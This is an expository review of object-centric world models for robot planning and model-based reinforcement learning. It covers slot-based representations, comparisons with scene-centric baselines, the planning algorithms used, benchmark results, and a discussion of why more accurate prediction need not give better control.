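# Object-centric world models for planning and model-based reinforcement learning: does better prediction give better control?

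## What an object-centric world model is and how it is used to choose actions

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given the past and an action. A robot can use such a model to try out a movement before making it, and a game-playing program can use one to practise on imagined games. An object-centric world model represents its internal state as a set of vectors, each meant to stand for one object. For a robot arm that pushes a block across a table, one vector would describe the gripper, another the block and another the table. A scene-centric model instead represents the whole image as one vector or as a grid of image patches, so no part of its state is reserved for the block.

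World models are older than the current systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, and in 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a neural network's simulation of their environment. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the action, it can generate whole trajectories by running repeatedly on its own output, and a downstream component uses those trajectories to make decisions. Work on object-centric models long concentrated on prediction, and most tests of decision-making date from 2025 and 2026.

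The basic scheme has an encoder, a predictor and sometimes a decoder. The encoder turns an observation $o_t$, usually a camera image, into a much smaller state $z_t$. The predictor takes a state and an action $a_t$ and computes the next state. The decoder turns a state back into an image:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat o_t = \mathrm{dec}(\hat z_t).$$

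A hat marks a prediction. Repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output and the next action gives a sequence of predicted states, called a rollout. Errors accumulate because each step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Some models add a reward predictor, which estimates the agent's current reward from the state.

The decoder is optional because it has no part in the prediction. It shows people what the model predicts, and it can also supply a training signal. If the decoder can rebuild the image from $z_t$, then $z_t$ must hold most of what was in the image. This kind of training is called reconstruction. The alternative, joint-embedding prediction (JEPA), trains the predictor to match the encoder's output for the next image, without producing pixels.

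### Slots and particles

In most object-centric models the state is a set of $K$ vectors called slots. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, the usual way to compute them. A vision network first computes $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each small region of the image. Slot Attention takes these vectors as input and outputs the slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$, with $K$ far smaller than $N$. In the original version the slots start as random draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread the network learns, and a few rounds of the same update refine them (three in the original experiments).

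Each round begins with a score for every pair of region and slot. Three learned linear maps do the preparation: $q$ turns a slot into a query, $k$ turns a region's features into a key, and $v$ turns the same features into a value. The score is the dot product of key and query, scaled by the dimension $D$ of these vectors, and a softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\; k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j), \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}.$$

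The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each region's weights add up to one across the slots, and a slot can gain weight on a region only if others lose it. In ordinary attention of this type, the sum would run over the image regions, and all the slots could attend to the same block. Suppose a region's scores for four slots are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The first slot gets 71% of the region and the other three get about 10% each. If the second slot's score also rises to 2, the first two slots get 44% each. Over several rounds, this competition tends to divide the image among the slots.

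Every slot then gathers the regions it has won. The module takes a weighted average of their values and passes the result to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that decides how much of the old slot to keep and how much to overwrite:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{l,j}}\; v(x_i), \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j,\, u_j).$$

A small network then usually refines the updated slot. Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres, except that the similarity measure and the update rule are learned.

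Slots come to represent objects through training, not because these equations require it. In the original object-discovery set-up, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks determine how the pictures combine into one image. A handful of short vectors has to reproduce the whole scene, and giving each vector one coherent thing is an efficient way to do it. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered images with up to six simple solids, this set-up scored 98.8 out of 100 for separating objects, compared with 60.4 when an ordinary network replaced Slot Attention. The method does not guarantee such a division, and on harder images slots can split one object between them or mix it with the background.

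Slots also have no fixed order. Shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output in the same way, so the block may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 4 for the next. Locatello and colleagues wanted this symmetry because it lets any slot represent any object. But it complicates planning, where a program must compare the block in the current image with the block in a goal image. Video models reduce this problem by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots, which helps each slot follow the same object.

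The predictor in an object-centric model is usually a transformer, a network in which every input vector can attend to every other. Its inputs are the slots. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) adds a projection of the action to every slot, and the transformer then computes the next set of slots. Attention between slots lets the predicted motion of the block depend on where the gripper is.

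A latent particle is an object vector with explicit parts for position, size, depth, transparency and appearance, whereas the numbers in a slot have no assigned meanings. Moving an object in the model's state therefore means changing its particle's position numbers and leaving its appearance alone. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) describes the particle model LPWM as learning its particles and their dynamics together, by reconstruction.

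### Three scene-centric models for comparison

An object-centric model needs to be compared with a baseline without separate object representations, and three systems usually serve as baselines. They differ in how much of the image they keep.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3. Its state combines a recurrent vector $h_t$, which carries memory forward, with a random discrete code $z_t$, which describes the current image. The model uses both to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. It learns online from rewards it collects while acting. With a single set of training settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum.

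*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps far more spatial detail. Its encoder is DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on ordinary images and kept frozen. It divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues train only a predictor, a transformer with about 19 million parameters, which computes the patch features of the next frame from up to three past frames and their actions. The training data are recorded trajectories without rewards. The model also has a decoder for visualisation. When they used the decoder's reconstruction error to train the predictor as well, success on a block-pushing task fell from 92% to 80%.

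In their results, replacing the spatial grid of patches with DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image reduced success on the same task from 90% to 44%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that patch features already contain some information about objects. DINO-WM is therefore a strong comparison for slots, but not a clean example of a model without object information.

LeWorldModel, or LeWM, goes to the other extreme. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, compress each image into one vector of 192 numbers and train encoder and predictor together from pixels, about 15 million parameters in all. Joint training of this sort invites collapse: if the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the predictor is always right and the model is useless. LeWM prevents this with a second term in its loss,

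$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is a batch of encoded images and SIGReg measures how far their distribution is from a standard Gaussian. It does so by projecting the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and applying a statistical test of normality along each. A collapsed encoder puts every image at one point, which looks nothing like a Gaussian, and so incurs a high loss.

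In the comparison that Donninelli and Panizon reproduce, LeWM, which uses a single vector, succeeds in 84.7% of episodes on the block-pushing task, against 74.0% for DINO-WM without measurements of the agent's own body. The weak results of a single DINOv2 vector thus seem to come more from how DINOv2 was trained than from the use of one vector. On a three-dimensional task with a robot arm, DINO-WM does better, with 86.0% against 67.3% for LeWM. Maes and colleagues found a plausible reason when they fitted simple regressions from LeWM's vector to the true physical state. The regressions recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.991) but its rotation hardly at all (0.124, against 0.828 from DINO-WM's features).

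### Learning a policy in imagination

A world model can be used to choose actions in two ways. One is to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions, on experience simulated by the model. DreamerV3 is the standard example.

Its training in imagination starts from states that the encoder has computed from stored experience. The policy network, called the actor, picks an action; the world model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode goes on; the actor picks again. After 16 such steps the rollout stops. A further network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from any given state, and DreamerV3 combines its estimates with the predicted rewards into a target, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

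$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T.$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $\lambda$ sets the balance between that estimate and the rollout, and $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards slightly. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to make actions more probable when their target exceeds the critic's estimate. Rewards just past the end of the rollout keep about 95% of their weight ($0.997^{16} \approx 0.95$), so in tasks with distant rewards much of the target comes from the critic's estimate.

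When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it encodes the image and samples an action from the actor without searching through possible futures, so acting takes little compute. But the actor is trained for a particular reward, so a new task needs a new reward and more training. An object-centric version replaces the state with slots, which the actor and critic take as input.

### Planning with the model

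The other way is to leave the model unchanged and search for good actions at the moment of acting. The agent receives a goal image, which shows the situation it should bring about, and looks for a sequence of actions whose rollout ends near it. Because predictions drift, the agent usually carries out only the first action or the first few, then takes a new image and plans again. This is called model predictive control (MPC). The model can be learned without rewards, and switching to a new task requires only a new goal image.

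The number that the planner minimises is the goal cost. For a rollout of $H$ steps with slots it is usually

$$J(a_1,\dots,a_H) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big\| \hat s_{H}^{\,j} - s_{g}^{\,j} \big\|^2,$$

the squared distance between the predicted final slots and the slots $s_g$ that the encoder finds in the goal image. DINO-WM applies the same formula to patches and LeWM to its single vector. With slots the formula makes sense only if slot $j$ holds the same object on both sides. Spieler and colleagues therefore run the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of predicted and goal slots with the smallest total distance, before they compute the cost. Models whose slots keep a stable order can skip that step.

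Most of these searches use one of three algorithms. The cross-entropy method (CEM) needs only the cost of a proposed plan from the model. Maes and colleagues use a version that works as follows.

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it, roll each one out in the world model and compute its goal cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the elites.
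4. Set the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the elites.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to 30 times, and return the final mean as the plan.

Their plans have five blocks of five actions each, covering 25 environment steps, and the agent carries out the whole plan before planning again. CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and the search gets harder as the number of values to choose grows. A 15-step plan for a robot arm with seven action dimensions requires choosing 105 values.

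Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples, scores and resamples plans, but it weights the elites by cost, whereas CEM weights them equally. Elite $i$, with cost $J_i$, gets a weight $e^{-\tau J_i}$, so lower-cost plans influence the mean more, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much more. Spieler and colleagues use a variant that starts each search from the previous plan shifted by one step and includes some sequences proposed by a learned policy.

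Gradient descent on the actions uses the fact that the world model is a neural network, and therefore differentiable. It takes one action sequence, rolls it out, computes the goal cost and works backwards through every step of the rollout to find how the cost changes with each action. It then moves all the actions a little in the direction that lowers the cost,

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a J,$$

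with step size $\eta$, and repeats. One consequence of the differences is easy to overlook. CEM uses only the ranking of the costs, so multiplying every cost by ten changes nothing. In MPPI and gradient descent the same change would alter the weights or the size of the steps, and the settings would need tuning again.

| Planner and settings | Sequences per round | Rounds | Predictor steps per plan |
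|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, Maes and colleagues, block-pushing | 300 | 30 | 45,000 |
| MPPI, Spieler and colleagues | 64 | 5 | 4,800 |
| Gradient descent, Spieler and colleagues, 15-step plans | 1 | 3 | 45, plus the backward passes |

Gradient descent needs by far the least computation, but a single action sequence can get stuck on a poor plan that no small change seems to improve. Zhou and colleagues tested CEM and gradient descent with DINO-WM, without replanning. CEM succeeded 86% of the time on the block-pushing task and 80% in a simple maze, compared with 28% and 22% for gradient descent. Adding replanning to CEM raised its success rate to 90% on block-pushing and 98% in the maze. Spieler and colleagues give gradient descent a better starting point by using a plan that a learned policy proposes.

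### What the number of vectors costs

The size of the state matters when a planner calls the predictor thousands of times for one decision. DINO-WM represents one image as 196 patches of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 in total. Spieler and colleagues use 4 slots of 128 numbers each, or 512, which is 147 times fewer.

Slots reduce the computation for attention even more. A transformer compares every input vector with itself and every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of vectors. One image requires $196^2 = 38{,}416$ comparisons with patches and $4^2 = 16$ with slots, which is a reduction by a factor of 2,401. The factor is the same if the predictor attends to three frames at once. Other parts of the transformer process each vector separately, so slots reduce their computation by a factor of only 49.

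Actual running times improve less than these ratios suggest, because graphics processors handle large batches of comparisons efficiently and every model has fixed overheads. LeWM uses one vector per image and DINO-WM uses about 200, but Maes and colleagues measured only a 48-fold speed-up with the same planning set-up. Spieler and colleagues report that one planning step takes 144 seconds with DINO-WM, 4.2 seconds with slots and MPPI, and 0.42 seconds with slots and gradient descent, all on the same type of processor. These times differ partly because the planners test different numbers of sequences and because DINO-WM works on images of 224 by 224 pixels while the slot model works on 64 by 64. The tenfold gap between the two slot versions comes from the planner alone.

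The encoder has to process all the image regions to find the slots, but it runs only once per planning step, and the many rollouts that follow use only the slots. Slots are more compact than the representations in patch models, but not more compact than LeWM's, which has 192 numbers to the slots' 512. The case for slots over LeWM therefore depends on whether they produce better plans.

### Tasks and measures

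Two simulated tasks recur throughout this research. In PushT, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block across a flat surface to the position and orientation shown in a goal image. The pusher can only push, so a badly placed push turns the block the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues built a training set of 18,500 trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise. An episode usually counts as a success if the pusher and block end within 20 pixels of their goal positions and the block is within 20 degrees of its goal angle.

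In OGBench-Cube, a 3D task, a simulated robot arm with a gripper must pick up a cube and place it less than 4 centimetres from a target position. The arm's position does not affect success. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random policy succeeds in 48% of episodes, against 2% on PushT, and attributes this to the lack of a condition on the arm. The choice of goals probably contributes too. The researchers take each goal from 25 steps after the start in the same recorded trajectory, and the cube may hardly have moved in many of these pairs. If those baselines apply to LeWM's results, its 67.3% on this task is less than 20 points above chance, while its 84.7% on PushT is more than 80 points above.

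Success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task, measures control directly, but it is noisy. Many studies test 50 episodes, and Spieler and colleagues calculate that a score of 64% is then compatible with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 76%. A difference of five or ten points between two models means little without more episodes or several training runs.

Two measures compare predicted images with real ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and local structure and reaches 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between the resulting features, so lower is better. When Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on growing amounts of PushT data, prediction and success improved together:

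| Training trajectories | SSIM | LPIPS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.949 | 0.056 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.013 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 0.981 | 0.007 | 72% |
| 18,500 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 92% |

The last step raises success by 20 points but changes SSIM by only 0.006. Most of a PushT image is empty background that any model predicts well, so the block has little effect on the score. When different models are compared, the one with the better image score can even succeed less often. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of their model with different frozen encoders on Wall, a task where the agent must go through a door to another room. The version with an ordinary image-classification network had an LPIPS of 0.002 (lower is better) and succeeded in 12% of episodes. The version with DINOv2's single summary vector had a worse LPIPS of 0.004 but succeeded in 58%. The decoders may explain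 some of this mismatch, since a model that doesn't predict pixels needs a separately trained decoder to get an image score.

Two measures of slot quality compare the slots' attention masks with the true outlines of the objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures how often the slots group pairs of object pixels together or apart as the true outlines do. It is corrected for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Mean best overlap (mBO) is the average, over all true objects, of each object's overlap with its best-matching slot mask. The two can disagree because FG-ARI ignores the background. If a slot covers the T-block and half the table behind it, the extra area doesn't lower FG-ARI but greatly lowers mBO.

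Nazirjonov and colleagues use the video versions of both, which compare masks over a whole clip and so penalise a slot that switches objects halfway. They also point out a weakness that image scores share. On OGBench-Cube, the large robot arm dominates the average and the small cube contributes little, even though success depends on the cube.

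## Why objects were proposed as a basis for planning, and the first tests

Slot quality matters for control only if splitting a scene into objects helps an agent act. The argument that it does starts from how quickly the number of possible scenes grows as objects are added. If 5 blocks on a table can each be in any of 10 positions, the scene has $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint states, ignoring the fact that two blocks can't share a position. A sixth block makes it a million. In the worst case, a model that treats the scene as a whole has to learn separately what an action does in each state. The physics is much simpler, because how a block slides depends on the block and whatever touches it, and the same rule holds for every block.

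### The combinatorial argument

Suppose a model has one rule for how an object moves by itself and another for how one object affects a second. The single-object rule has 10 cases to learn and the pair rule has $10 \times 10 = 100$. To predict the whole scene, the model applies the single-object rule to each of the 5 objects and the pair rule to each of the 20 ordered pairs, then adds up the effects. For any given action, the number of cases to learn is:

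| What the model learns | 5 objects | 6 objects |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for the whole scene | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A separate rule for every object and every ordered pair | 2,050 | 3,060 |
| One rule shared by all objects and one shared by all pairs | 110 | 110 |

Most of the saving comes from locality, here the assumption that objects affect one another only in pairs. Sharing the rules saves less, but it lets the model handle a sixth object without learning anything new. Sharing is also the basis for the claim of sample efficiency, because every observed step contains 5 examples of the single-object rule and 20 of the pair rule.

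The table exaggerates the gap in practice, because a neural network doesn't store a list of cases, and one that takes in the whole scene can still predict well in states similar to those it has seen. Formal results do show, however, that describing environments by objects can reduce the data needed. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) describes environments by objects and their interactions, and proves that the experience its learning algorithm needs grows only polynomially when the environment is deterministic. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends an older result to environments where the set of objects that affect one another changes from state to state. The number of possible interaction patterns then also grows exponentially, but roughly as a power of 2, compared with a power of 10 or more for the joint states in the example above.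 The saving in data is still exponential, and the model can be accurate in states that never appeared in its data.

The same reasoning covers new combinations of familiar objects. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, imagine a library of $N$ objects from which each scene draws $K$. With 4 cars and 2 per scene there are 6 possible scenes, and with 20 objects and 5 per scene there are 15,504. Their definition of compositional generalisation is that swapping objects in a scene should change the prediction only by the same swap:

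$$T(g s' \mid g s,\, g a) = T(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $T$ is the model's probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ under action $a$, and $g$ replaces objects with other known objects. The training data for a model with this property must include each object in at least one scene, but it need not include every scene. Two scenes are enough to show all four cars, and the model can then predict the other four scenes without training on them.

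Researchers use these terms differently. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that combinatorial generalisation has no agreed definition, and counts a change in the objects themselves, such as going from 2 stacked blocks to 3, as one kind. Zhao and colleagues keep the number of objects fixed, whereas the block-stacking tests below increase it.

Advocates also expected knowledge to transfer between tasks. In *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL*, van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber (2019) argued that an agent should assemble a model for each situation from objects and relations it already knows, rather than learn one model of everything. Similarly, someone playing *Space Invaders* thinks about ships and aliens and ignores the rest of the world.

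Researchers also hoped that people could inspect the plans. A decoder can draw each object separately, so a person can see which block the model predicts will fall. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, still list interpretability as a benefit of such models, but they caution that gains in policy learning often disappear outside the training distribution.

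### What the argument assumes

This approach depends on finding the objects first. Van Steenkiste and colleagues doubted that an ordinary network would do so on its own. Shown a red square and a blue triangle, it may represent "red, blue, square, triangle" without recording which colour goes with which shape. They thought finding the objects was the step researchers had neglected most, and they called the existing unsupervised methods brittle. The right division also depends on the task, since a stack of chairs is one object to someone moving it and several to someone who needs a seat. If the model puts two blocks in one slot, it can't apply the pair rule to their collision.

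The same rules must also apply to every object. This requires a common format, with position stored in the same place in every object's vector. The vector must also contain whatever makes objects behave differently. Two blocks that look alike but differ in weight will move differently after the same push, and the weight cannot be determined from a single image.

Interactions also have to be local. If the outcome depends on all 5 objects at once, the count goes back to 100,000. The model also has to connect each action to the right object, which the counting leaves out. In the car example, the command "right" moves a south-facing car west. Zhao and colleagues proved that a slot model can generalise perfectly to new combinations, but only if it learns to bind actions to the correct slots.

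### Stacking blocks: O2P2 and OP3

Janner, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning*, tested the idea with a model called O2P2. It receives an image together with the outline of each block, and encodes each block as a vector $o_k$ of 256 numbers. Its physics module is the counting argument written as a formula:

$$\bar o_k = o_k + f_1(o_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} f_2(o_k, o_j).$$

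The model applies the same two small networks to all objects, $f_1$ for a block by itself and $f_2$ for the effect of one block on another. The output $\bar o_k$ describes block $k$ after everything has come to rest, so the model skips the motion in between. A renderer turns the vectors back into an image, which provides the training signal.

Janner and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 simulated images of a block falling onto a platform that held up to four others. They tested it on rebuilding a tower shown in a goal image, often with more blocks than in training. Each action specified a block's shape, colour and orientation and where to drop it. The planner used CEM with five rounds of 1,000 samples. For each sample, it predicted where the dropped block would come to rest and measured the distance from that block's vector to the nearest block in the goal. It then dropped the best candidate,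 removed the matching block from the goal and repeated the search. The model had never been shown a building sequence, but the planner placed the bottom blocks first because the model predicted that a block released over empty space would fall.

They compared O2P2 with a version that skips the physics module, with a video prediction model called SAVP that has no separate objects, and with planners that used the true simulator in place of a learned model:

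| Source of predictions | What the cost compares | Towers built correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (blocks assumed to stay where released) | Object vectors | 0% |
| SAVP, learned | Pixels | 24% |
| O2P2, learned | Object vectors | 76% |
| True simulator | Pixels | 71% |
| True simulator | Pixels, one object at a time | 92% |

The two simulator rows matter most for the question of prediction and control. Both planners had perfect predictions, but one did 21 points better because it compared one object at a time. The other used a pixel cost and often dropped a single large block that covered the area of several small ones, which scores well on pixels but ruins the tower. O2P2, with imperfect predictions and a better cost, did slightly better than the perfect simulator with a pixel cost. The comparison with SAVP is weaker evidence because SAVP also planned with a pixel cost, so the 52-point gap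 combines any effect of objects on prediction with their effect on the goal cost.

Janner and colleagues also ran O2P2 on a real robot arm, where it built 17 of 25 towers. They found the blocks with a colour filter and added a penalty on predicted movement, which favoured placing blocks where they would stay put. To illustrate transfer, they gave the same model other goals without retraining it, such as building the tallest possible tower, but reported no success rates. They also published heatmaps of where the planner wanted to drop each block. The heatmaps make the plans easy to inspect, but nobody tested whether a person could use them to spot a bad plan.

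O2P2 needed the outline of every block. *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with OP3, which, like O2P2, uses functions shared across objects and across pairs of objects. OP3 starts from random guesses for the object vectors and corrects them repeatedly, using the error between the image they generate and the real one. It was trained on O2P2's data, with at most five blocks in view, and tested on O2P2's goal images, which had up to nine blocks in new arrangements such as bridges and pyramids. OP3 built 82% of the towers correctly, 6 points more than O2P2, but neither percentage has a measure of spread, so the lead may not mean much. The more important result is that OP3 matched O2P2 without outlines.

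The other experiment began with all the blocks already on the table, some of them in the way. Each action now specified where to pick and where to drop. Most randomly chosen picking points hit empty table, which wastes samples. Because OP3 has a separate vector for each block, the planner could instead choose a block and get its location from the model.

| Blocks | SAVP, picks a point | OP3, picks a point | OP3, picks a block |
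|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 28% | 41% | 55% |

The two OP3 columns come from the same model, so better prediction can't explain the gain of 14 to 25 points between them. Knowing the blocks' locations made the search easier, a benefit that isn't part of the counting argument. OP3's success rate falls from 91% to 55% as the number of blocks rises from one to three. Sharing the rules keeps the number of things to learn constant, but the number of possible plans still grows with every block.

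Both tests avoided much of what makes robot control hard. Spieler and colleagues point out that the two systems relied on predefined high-level actions, while theirs plans with low-level control signals. In O2P2 one action covers the whole fall of a block, and on the real arm an automatic routine did the picking. The planners never had to close a gripper at the right moment, and with one prediction per drop, errors had little chance to build up.

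### SlotFormer and the PHYRE puzzles

Next, *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) applied transformers to slots. It first trained SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention, and then trained a transformer to predict the next frame's slots from those of several earlier frames. During training the transformer received its own predictions as input, as it would in a real rollout. When it received the true slots during training instead, its image error (LPIPS, where lower is better) on videos of colliding solids rose from 0.080 to 0.106.

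SlotFormer predicted video well. On CLEVRER, a harder set of collision videos, its LPIPS error over 42 predicted steps was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the best of four baselines. Its rollouts also helped another network answer questions about what would happen next, raising accuracy from 87.3% to 93.3%.

The planning test used PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The player adds one red ball to the opening scene, choosing its size and position, so that a green ball ends up touching a blue or purple object. Wu and colleagues drew each candidate ball into the first frame, predicted the following frames with SlotFormer, and used a trained classifier to estimate its chance of success. They ranked 10,000 predefined candidates this way and tried them in order. The score, AUCCESS, is higher when puzzles are solved in fewer attempts, up to a limit of 100.

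SlotFormer scored 82.0, with a spread of 1.1 over ten splits of the puzzles. A classifier that saw only the slots of the first frame, with no rollout, scored 80.7. Predicting the future therefore added 1.3 points, about as much as the scores vary between splits. Random guessing scores 13.7, so nearly all of the gain over chance came from the first frame. The best competing method reached 86.2, but it used true object masks, which SlotFormer did not have. The test puzzles came from the same templates as the training puzzles, so the result is weak evidence of how well SlotFormer handles new kinds of scene.

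The assumption that objects are found correctly also caused problems. SAVi often missed the green and grey balls against PHYRE's white background, which Wu and colleagues fixed by making the background black.

PHYRE has a single decision at the start, and SlotFormer has no input for actions because the red ball is part of the picture. Wu and colleagues left action-conditioned prediction for future work. They also wanted to train the slots and the dynamics together, and to represent uncertainty, because SlotFormer predicts only one future. They acknowledged that the slot models it builds on did not yet scale to real-world video.

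### Slots without a world model

An agent can also use slots without predicting anything. In model-free reinforcement learning, the policy learns directly from reward and has no world model. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, used this setting to find out which tasks benefit from object vectors. They trained several slot encoders on a million random scenes of coloured shapes, and then trained policies on top for 2 million steps, with three random seeds each. The four main tasks were:

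- moving to a blue square without touching other objects (goal);
- pushing the blue square to a corner (interaction);
- moving to the one object that has no duplicate (object comparison);
- moving to the one object with a unique colour or shape (property comparison).

| What the policy receives | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object states | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
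| Ordinary image network, trained with the policy | 98.7% | 78.4% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| SLATE slots | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Slot Attention slots | 98.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| IODINE object vectors | 91.6% | 0.3% | 69.8% | 62.4% |

In the comparison tasks, the ordinary network did no better than picking one of the four objects at random, while the policies with Slot Attention or SLATE slots (SLATE decodes its slots with a transformer) matched those that received the true states. The slot-based policies also worked with new numbers of objects. After training with four, the SLATE policy still succeeded more than 91% of the time with six. New colours were harder, and its success on object comparison fell from 95.0% to 64.7% when both colours were unfamiliar.

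Slots brought no advantage in the goal task, where an ordinary network already succeeded almost every time. In the interaction task, the only one that involved pushing, most slot encoders failed completely. SLATE only matched the ordinary network, which needed fewer steps and much less computing time to learn. This weakens the case for slots, since contact between objects is where they should help a planner.

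Part of the failure may have come from how the policy processed the object vectors. Yoon and colleagues passed the slots to the policy through a transformer. When they passed the true object states the same way, success on the interaction task was 2.7%. Replacing the transformer with a simpler network raised it to 79.5%. A different way of combining the vectors raised a larger Slot Attention model from 4.7% to 27.3% but lowered SLATE from 78.7% to 10.3%, so the best method for one encoder was poor for another.

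Slot quality did not predict which encoder would work. In the interaction task, Slot Attention had a higher FG-ARI than SLATE (0.936 against 0.919) and half the reconstruction error, yet it never succeeded. The correlation between FG-ARI and success was negative across all four tasks, but this is weak evidence that better slots reduce success, because there were only four encoders and all of them separated the objects well. Yoon and colleagues suggest that once the separation is good enough, further improvement makes no difference to the policy. In a robot reaching task, SLATE split some objects between slots and failed to capture the robot's finger properly, but its policy still learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the alternatives they tried.

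## Why a more accurate predictor may not give better control

In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, one slot encoder had half the reconstruction error of the other but never pushed the square into its corner, while the other succeeded 79% of the time. Researchers have found similar results for years in world models without slots, and an old theorem helps explain them.

### What a small one-step error guarantees

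The simulation lemma compares the return (total discounted reward) that a policy earns in the real environment with the return that the same policy earns in a model of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount $\gamma$, so the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest gap between true and predicted reward. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest $L_1$ distance between the true and predicted distributions over next states, which means adding up the differences in probability over all next states. Both limits must hold in every state and for every policy. Then

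$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the return in the real environment and $\hat V^\pi$ the return in the model.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect reward model and a transition error of 0.01, the bound on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality is $0.99 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 0.01^2) = 49.5$. A transition error of 0.01 means that the model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states. The highest possible return is 100, and a policy that earns 80 in the model could earn as little as 30.5 in reality. A reward error of 0.01 would add only 1 point to the bound. The transition error has a larger effect because, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, it is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon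 $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps here.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Its usual proof lets the model misplace another half percent at every step without limit, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr corrected this, and with a perfect reward model their bound becomes

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\big(2(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\epsilon_T\big)},$$

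which gives 33.1 in the example. They also proved that no smaller bound is possible. In their worst case, the real environment pays 1 at every step forever, while the model includes a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing. The real return is 100 and the model's is 66.9.

An agent that follows the policy that looks best in the model can lose up to twice this gap compared with the best real policy, or 66.2 points out of 100. The bound is higher for most models in this field, because DINO-WM and the usual slot predictors output a single next state. If that state is off by any amount, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound rises to 99.

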